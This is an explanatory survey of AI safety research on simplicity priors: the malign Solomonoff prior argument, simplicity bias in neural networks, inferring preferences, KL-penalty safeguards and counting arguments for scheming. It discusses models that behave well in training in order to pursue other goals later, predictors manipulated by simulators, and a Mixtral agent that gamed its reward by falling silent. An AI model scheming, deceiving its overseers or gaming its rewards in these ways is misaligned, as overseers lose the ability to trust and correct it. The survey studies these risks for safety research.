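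Wyeth (2025) argues in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that the danger should fade with time. A hypothesis that predicts an intervention at a particular moment has to specify that moment, and fewer than $2^{20}$ moments, about a million, have descriptions shorter than 20 bits. Moments with short descriptions therefore become rare, and the predictor learns that interventions don't happen. But Wyeth concedes that this could take many years, and that the risk is highest around important decisions.

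### Is the prior at fault, or the Cartesian agent?

Xu called the Solomonoff prior strange and suggested that the problem might not matter in practice because the prior is so hard to compute. Vanessa Kosoy, who develops mathematical theories of agents, disagreed in a review of Xu's post. In her view, any sufficiently powerful agent is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, is Cartesian, and can work out which civilisations are common in simple universes.

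Her review describes a being whom wizards summon to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws, but they don't explain why it sees the world from its own position rather than a milkmaid's. A simulation would explain that, since simulators who wanted to influence the being would simulate its point of view and not the milkmaid's. The being concludes that it is in such a simulation, and it serves the simulators.

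Kosoy traces the problem to bridge rules. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses have to predict its inputs, so each physical theory needs a bridge rule to identify those inputs among all the events in the world. In the table above, this is the reading rule, which adds 300 bits to the intended hypothesis. Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, needs no bridge rules. She says malign hypotheses can still occur in it but no longer have an astronomical advantage.

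A commenter doubted this would be enough, because the agents would still benefit from concentrating on influential decisions. One proposed safeguard is to act only when the predictor is almost certain. But a hypothesis that is 30 bits shorter than its rival has 99.9999999% of the probability, so a threshold at that level helps only if the intended hypothesis is at most 30 bits longer than the malign one.

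Another commenter asked why a clever machine would accept the simulators' story when Kosoy, a clever human, does not. Kosoy answered that humans have not yet worked out which civilisations are common in simple universes. If working that out explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain, people might believe the story too.

Wyeth had long rejected Christiano's argument on the grounds that reasoning with the universal prior is correct. If the prior gives a high probability to a simulation, then so should we, and nobody is being deceived. Conversations at a conference partly changed Wyeth's mind. The prior contains no assumption that the data come from a computer or a living thing rather than from the inside of a star or a dust cloud. We know that anything that makes predictions is a machine or an organism, so we aren't surprised that our data come from one.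 Under Solomonoff induction, this is a coincidence that needs explaining, which favours worlds whose rulers single out decision-makers. Wyeth compares this to inferring that God exists from the fact that one thinks.

Wyeth then lists the conditions for manipulation. The agents' universe must have simple laws, and intelligence must evolve there, because a program that already defined intelligence could point to our predictor directly. Intelligence must also evolve fairly early, because late times may take many bits to specify. The inhabitants must care a lot about other universes, have enough computing power to simulate them, and perhaps coordinate with rival manipulators. Our universe must be computable and preferably simple, and our predictor must be able to reason about theirs. Xu had already answered the point about lateness by noting that a short program can specify a very large number,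 and that the intended hypothesis also has to specify when the camera starts recording. Wyeth found no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guessed that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

### The same conclusion without Solomonoff induction

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, replaces the universal prior with a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what its users will observe. Humanity asks it whether, ten years later, the president will approve of having gone to war with an alien neighbour or of having surrendered. By ordinary reasoning, war would go well. But the oracle reasons that other civilisations could, with few resources, run millions of simulations of this moment that contain little more than the oracle, and make surrender look good in all of them. It concludes that it is probably in one of these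 simulations, so it predicts approval for surrender.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is asking for a probability at all. Suppose, to use our own numbers, that the oracle gives a 99% probability to a simulation that rewards surrender and 1% to the real world, where war is better. If the decision affects a million times as much in the real world, war has the higher expected value by about 10,000 to 1. People who care about consequences on that scale should weight each possibility by how much depends on it, and will then mostly act as if they were in the real world.

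If Matolcsi is right, switching to a different simplicity prior is not a reliable defence. Solomonoff's prior only provides a way to weight observers when there are infinitely many, and Matolcsi suspects that this part of the argument has caused more confusion than insight. The oracle version, however, has to assume that a reasoner should count its possible copies in simulations when it estimates where it is.

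### Do the simulators have enough computing power?

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in 2024. The simulated agents run inside a program, so they can compute only what programs can compute. They cannot simulate anyone who uses the universal prior, because it is uncomputable. If their targets use a computable approximation instead, defenders of the argument need to show that the agents can influence it, which they had not done by then.

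Simulating the targets also leads to a regress. The agents' universe simulates ours, which contains a predictor that runs many programs, including the one that generates the agents' universe. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the predictor reads the agents' message, that moment is in the agents' past, and they can no longer choose what to write. Practical people would also choose a predictor that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is very slow. The agents can therefore influence the universal prior but cannot reason about it well enough, and they cannot influence the predictors that they can reason about.

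The best answer to the regress objection is that the agents can reason about the predictor without running it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess what will impress the officials without building a copy of the government. Also, the camera's data do not depend on the forecasts until the first important decision, so if our universe is computable, the agents can simulate the data up to that point without simulating the predictor. They then need only general reasons to believe that their hypothesis has a high weight.

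nostalgebraist replied that a small approximation error can change the outcome completely. A model of airflow that leaves out the thin layer of air next to a wing gets the forces on the wing wrong, however thin the layer is. Reflective oracles, which Leike and colleagues used to let agents reason about one another, can make this kind of self-reference consistent. But as another commenter noted, the only consistent answer may be random noise, or there may be many consistent answers and no way for the agents to choose among them. Without a mathematical model of the whole situation, it remains unclear whether general reasoning is precise enough.

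### Defences and practical predictors

One proposed defence is a speed prior, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This would penalise programs in which agents need billions of years to evolve and study other universes. Xu thinks it might help, but reports an objection from Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher. Hubinger's objection is that a fast program can search for a second program to make the predictions, and a quick search may settle on one that runs more slowly than necessary, which leaves time for manipulation.

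One could also choose the universal machine at random, based on precise details of our history. The agents would then have to simulate that history exactly to learn which machine we use, and until they did, they could no longer concentrate on users whose machine favours them. This defence fails if exact simulation takes little compute for some of the agents, or if manipulators in different universes can coordinate.

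Rival manipulators may not cancel one another out. A hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with the length of its program, so the simplest universe whose manipulators care about a given decision may outweigh all the others combined. There would be nobody to manipulate if everyone recognised the danger and avoided the prior, but Xu doubts that this would happen everywhere, since a civilisation with enormous computing power might start using the prior before anyone there noticed the problem.

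Few participants expect the argument to matter soon. Matolcsi writes that it probably doesn't matter in the real world in the intermediate term, and Wyeth is unsure whether the question is purely academic. Kosoy is the most worried, because she expects the problem to arise in any powerful Cartesian agent. Xu notes that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks.

Commenters on Wyeth's post discussed a computable version of Solomonoff induction that limits the length and running time of its programs. One defended it because its total error is still bounded relative to any program within those limits. Another replied that a program with its own goals can stay within that bound and choose when to make its few deliberate errors. The time limit also usually excludes full simulations of our universe, so the remaining hypotheses are shortcuts, and one may itself be a learning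 program with a different prior.

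## What can simplicity arguments show about trained AI systems?

Developers build AI systems by training neural networks, not by listing programs and weighting them by length. A neural network computes outputs from inputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs fit the training examples. A large network can fit the same examples in an enormous number of ways. Most of these would fail on new inputs, yet trained networks usually do well on new inputs. One explanation is that networks have a simplicity bias, meaning that they tend to learn hypotheses with short descriptions in some language.

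### Random networks compute simple functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on functions that take seven bits and return one. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) such functions. The researchers drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. To measure a function's complexity K, they used a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated patterns.

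The probability that a random network computes a particular function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the function's complexity. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$. These two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity.

A slightly weaker bias would tip this balance toward complex functions. If the probability fell only as $2^{-0.8K}$, the functions of complexity 100 would together be $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as likely as those of complexity 50. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the weights from a wider distribution. With the widest distribution, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network usually computed one of them.

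They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the 64 examples, and a learner that picked one of them uniformly at random would do no better than chance. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one. Both did badly on very complex targets. Applying Bayes's rule to the probabilities from random weights also predicted fairly well how complex the trained networks' functions would be, so the bias in this experiment came mostly from the network's design rather than from the training method. Image-recognition networks showed a similar pattern, but Mingard and colleagues expect that large language models also depend on biases that training adds.

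### Is the universal prior a standard for neural networks?

Mingard and colleagues suggest looking for links between their result and the optimality of Solomonoff induction, which Solomonoff called a "gold standard" for induction systems. Sterkenburg is sceptical because the universal prior's guarantees come from dominance, which doesn't require giving shorter programs more weight. One can define the same class of priors by feeding suitable universal machines biased coin tosses instead of fair ones. A program's weight then no longer depends only on its length, but the guarantees are unchanged.

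Sterkenburg also points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, given the right choice of universal machine and limits on its computation. Saying that neural networks approximate it therefore doesn't distinguish them from any other computable predictor. As advice to developers, "approximate the universal prior" means little more than "include as many hypotheses as possible", and every computable approximation loses the guarantee that made Solomonoff induction attractive.

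This criticism doesn't invalidate the measurements. Mingard and colleagues took their compression measure from earlier work, and other complexity measures gave similar results, so the experiment could have failed. The experiment is good evidence that small networks favour functions that are simple in a fairly ordinary language, though it doesn't show that this language suits every kind of data. Sterkenburg recommends asking which kinds it suits.

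Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove a more exact connection. They start from the learning coefficient, λ, a measure of simplicity that describes how rare good parameter settings are in a statistical model. The share of settings whose expected loss is within t of the best shrinks roughly as $t^{\lambda}$, so with λ = 10, halving t makes good settings about a thousand times rarer. In well-behaved models, λ is half the number of parameters.

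For any computable model that meets certain conditions, Troiani and Murfet construct a single program that picks a parameter setting at random and generates data from it. No program can pick a real number with infinite precision, so theirs starts with a coarse region of settings and narrows it as the data grow. The error in the log probability at step t is at most $1/t^2$, so the errors sum to less than 1.65 over all steps. By dominance, the universal prior's total log loss on n data points then exceeds that of the best setting by at most about λ log n plus a constant. For a million data points and λ = 10, the λ log n term is about 200 bits.

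This link holds for any choice of universal machine, because changing the machine affects only the constant. However, it gives only an upper bound, and some other program may predict the data far better. It also concerns Bayesian averages over all parameter settings, whereas ordinary training produces a single network.

### Inferring what people want

Some researchers hope that AI systems can learn people's goals by watching what they do. People make mistakes, so the system has to separate what a person wants from how well the person pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate the two. The paper models a person as a reward function, which scores the possible actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy.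 It assumes that the system knows the person's policy perfectly and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

For example, a man says he wants to save money but gambles every Friday. The natural explanation is that he wants to save and has a weak will. He could also be a perfect planner whose reward is 1 for each action he takes and 0 for any other. Or he could want nothing and follow a fixed routine. He could even want to lose money but pursue every goal the way a weak-willed person would pursue its opposite. All these explanations predict the same behaviour, including his answers to questions, so neither observing him longer nor asking him can show which is right.

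Simplicity can't separate these explanations. Take the shortest explanation of the man's policy, which consists of a planner and a reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so describing the policy takes at most a few more bits than describing the explanation. A few more lines of code turn the policy into either the perfect planner with matching wants or the fixed routine, so both are within a small constant of the shortest possible explanation. The explanation with reversed goals is only two minus signs longer than the natural one.

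The proof works in any language that can briefly express a few operations, such as picking the action with the highest score or reversing a sign. It fails in a language where the true explanation is the single symbol 0, but designing that language requires already knowing the explanation. Even a difference of ten bits would make one explanation about a thousand times as probable as another, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the true goals to have a shorter description than the reversed ones, because reversing the signs twice restores the original.

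Mindermann and Armstrong go further and conjecture that the true explanation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how much the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for wine or chocolate. People also disagree about which choices are rational. The conjecture is plausible but unproven. They propose building in assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to err. People often agree when they judge one another's goals, so they presumably share such assumptions already. The theorem therefore allows a system to learn goals from behaviour if it starts with more than a preference for simplicity.

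### Keeping an agent close to human behaviour

Developers usually train a language model to predict human text and then train it further with rewards. Because the rewards never capture exactly what developers want, developers commonly add a penalty for departing from the original predictive model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence, on average, the new model's behaviour gives that it didn't come from the old one. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this safeguard can fail when the predictive model is a Bayesian imitator of people.

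Because its data is limited, the imitator has to assign some probability to actions that people would never take. Suppose it gives such an action a probability of one in a million. This hardly affects its log loss. But an agent that takes the action incurs a penalty of only about 20 bits, whereas a penalty measured against real human behaviour would be infinite.

Their main theorem is that, after an event that has never occurred before, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible reward. Its total penalty is at most about the number of bits needed to describe the reward function, the event and one further number, plus a small constant. This limit holds however safely the imitated people behaved.

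The proof resembles the malign prior argument but doesn't involve simulated agents. For every hypothesis about how people behave, the imitator also considers a variant that makes the same predictions until the new event and then predicts actions that pursue the reward. If the variant takes 60 more bits to specify, it starts with at least $2^{-60}$ of the original's weight. Data collected before the event can't lower that ratio, because both hypotheses predict it equally well. After the event, an agent can therefore switch to pursuing the reward for a total penalty of about 60 bits, even if it keeps doing so for years.

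More training data rules out a simple event as a trigger only if the data includes that event. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. This growth is slow for every universal machine, but the number of bits depends on the machine, so a developer can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular penalty is strict enough for a particular network.

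They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. One copy played a student, and an agent built on another copy played a teacher that received rewards when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a total penalty budget of about 29 bits per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then gave empty replies. Most of the penalty came from the first few silent turns, because after those the original model also assigned high probability to more silence.

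With half that budget, the teacher fell silent less reliably. This smaller budget still lets an agent settle into behaviour that the original model would produce in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers ignore their students even that often. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the teacher fell silent at least as often, which suggests that developers should watch the total penalty rather than the average per word. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the original model above the agent with the larger budget 89% of the time.

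The experiment shows that simple behaviour can be easy for an agent even when people rarely behave that way. It doesn't test whether the policies that earn the most reward are generally simple. Silence has a short description whatever reward it earns, and it only happened to earn a high reward here.

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about people that is still reasonably probable, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. As long as the true description of the people is among the hypotheses kept, the penalty is at least as strict as one measured against the people themselves.

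The choice of language still matters, because if human behaviour takes a long description in that language, the true hypothesis starts with little weight. The imitator must then keep more hypotheses to be sure of including the true one, so it asks for help more often. These requests become rare in the long run. But nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test when they proposed it.

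### Predicting scheming

A model schemes if it behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Carlsmith (2023) wrote in *Scheming AIs* that much of the case for expecting this rests on a counting argument. A model that wants what its trainers want needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it gain power for whatever it wants. There are thus many more possible schemers, so training might well produce one. Hubinger makes a similar argument by comparing such a model to a man who obeys God only out of fear of hell. Such a man may care about anything, whereas there is only one way to want exactly what God wants.

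A related argument is that training favours simple goals and a schemer's goal can be very simple. Carlsmith found this less persuasive because the reduction in complexity seemed small.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that fits the 992 examples gives wrong answers to the rest. A counting argument would therefore imply that the network fails on new problems, but it succeeded. Such failures are possible, since other researchers deliberately trained networks that fitted their examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. The weights of these networks were often close to those of networks that did well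 on new examples.

The reply refutes any argument that counts all functions equally. But Hubinger answered that the argument should count settings of the network's weights, and that more settings produce a given simple function than a given complex one. Mingard and colleagues' experiment supports this. Networks that learn addition needn't be rare if we count weight settings, so the success of ordinary training doesn't refute an argument about goals that counts the same way.

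The result of the weighted argument depends on the description language, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an honest model, one that does what its trainers intend, takes 50 bits to describe. A schemer takes 30 bits for "behave well in training for the sake of the following goal", plus a description of the goal. In a self-delimiting language, the weights of all possible goals add up to at most 1, however many goals there are, so the schemers' total weight is at most $2^{-30}$. If it is near that limit, the schemers outweigh the honest model by about a million to one. In a language that needs only 10 bits for the honest model but still 30 for the schemer's instruction, the honest model outweighs the schemers by at least a million to one.

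The outcome therefore depends on whether the trainers' intentions have a shorter description than the general plan of scheming in the language that the network's design and training favour. The number of possible goals doesn't determine this. Belrose and Pope similarly object that if "simple" just means "likely to result from training", nobody can tell by intuition which goals are simple.

They also doubt that networks have a separate place for a goal, which training could fill with any content. In their view, a network learns many habits suited to different situations, and people describe the result as a goal. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can succeed. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps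 0.1% or less. They give too little support for that number, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is improbable. One commenter replied that deception does take extra planning, but that a highly capable system would already be able to do it.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels fixed this, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. So training can favour the wrong simple goal when the data fit more than one, and a little varied data can correct it. The experiment provides little evidence about scheming, because this agent couldn't plan to deceive anyone, and a schemer would behave correctly on the varied levels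 too.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, compares the dispute to a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand about the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The chance is one third if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, one half if we pick its midpoint at random along a random radius, and one quarter if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how to draw the chord, and according to the post, the same is true of a "random" goal.

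A commenter objected that friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any reasonable way of sampling them. The author replied that hardly any of the possible genomes for animals at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. This shows that a small share of the possibilities need not mean a small probability, but it gives no reason to think that training selects for friendly goals as evolution selects for legs. The author accepts that counting can provide some evidence, though the evidence weakens as the assumed sampling method departs from real training.

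### A mismatched prior as a safety problem

Christiano sees the network's language as a source of danger. He argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses the wrong prior, one that doesn't match our beliefs about the world. With unlimited data the mismatch would hardly matter, because any two universal priors dominate each other. With limited data, the network may do better by learning an internal system that reasons about the world with a more suitable prior and using that system's predictions.

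Christiano expects the simplest such systems to pursue goals. One risk is that they generalise badly on the questions people care about most, which would put aligned AI at a disadvantage against AI whose goals never require answers to those questions. Another is that an internal system predicts well only while doing so serves some unrelated goal, and stops when nobody can check its answers. This is close to the malign prior argument, but it doesn't depend on simulated universes. Belrose and Pope reject the comparison because neural networks look nothing like Solomonoff induction. That weakens the analogy, but a network could still learn an internal reasoner for other reasons.

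Christiano would try to give the original system a prior good enough that no internal system could gain by using a different one. This requirement is more specific than simplicity. A system fails it if it can learn a prior that predictably does better than its own, whatever language we use to measure complexity. Christiano thinks there is a reasonable chance that the problem will matter in practice, but is unsure how serious it is.
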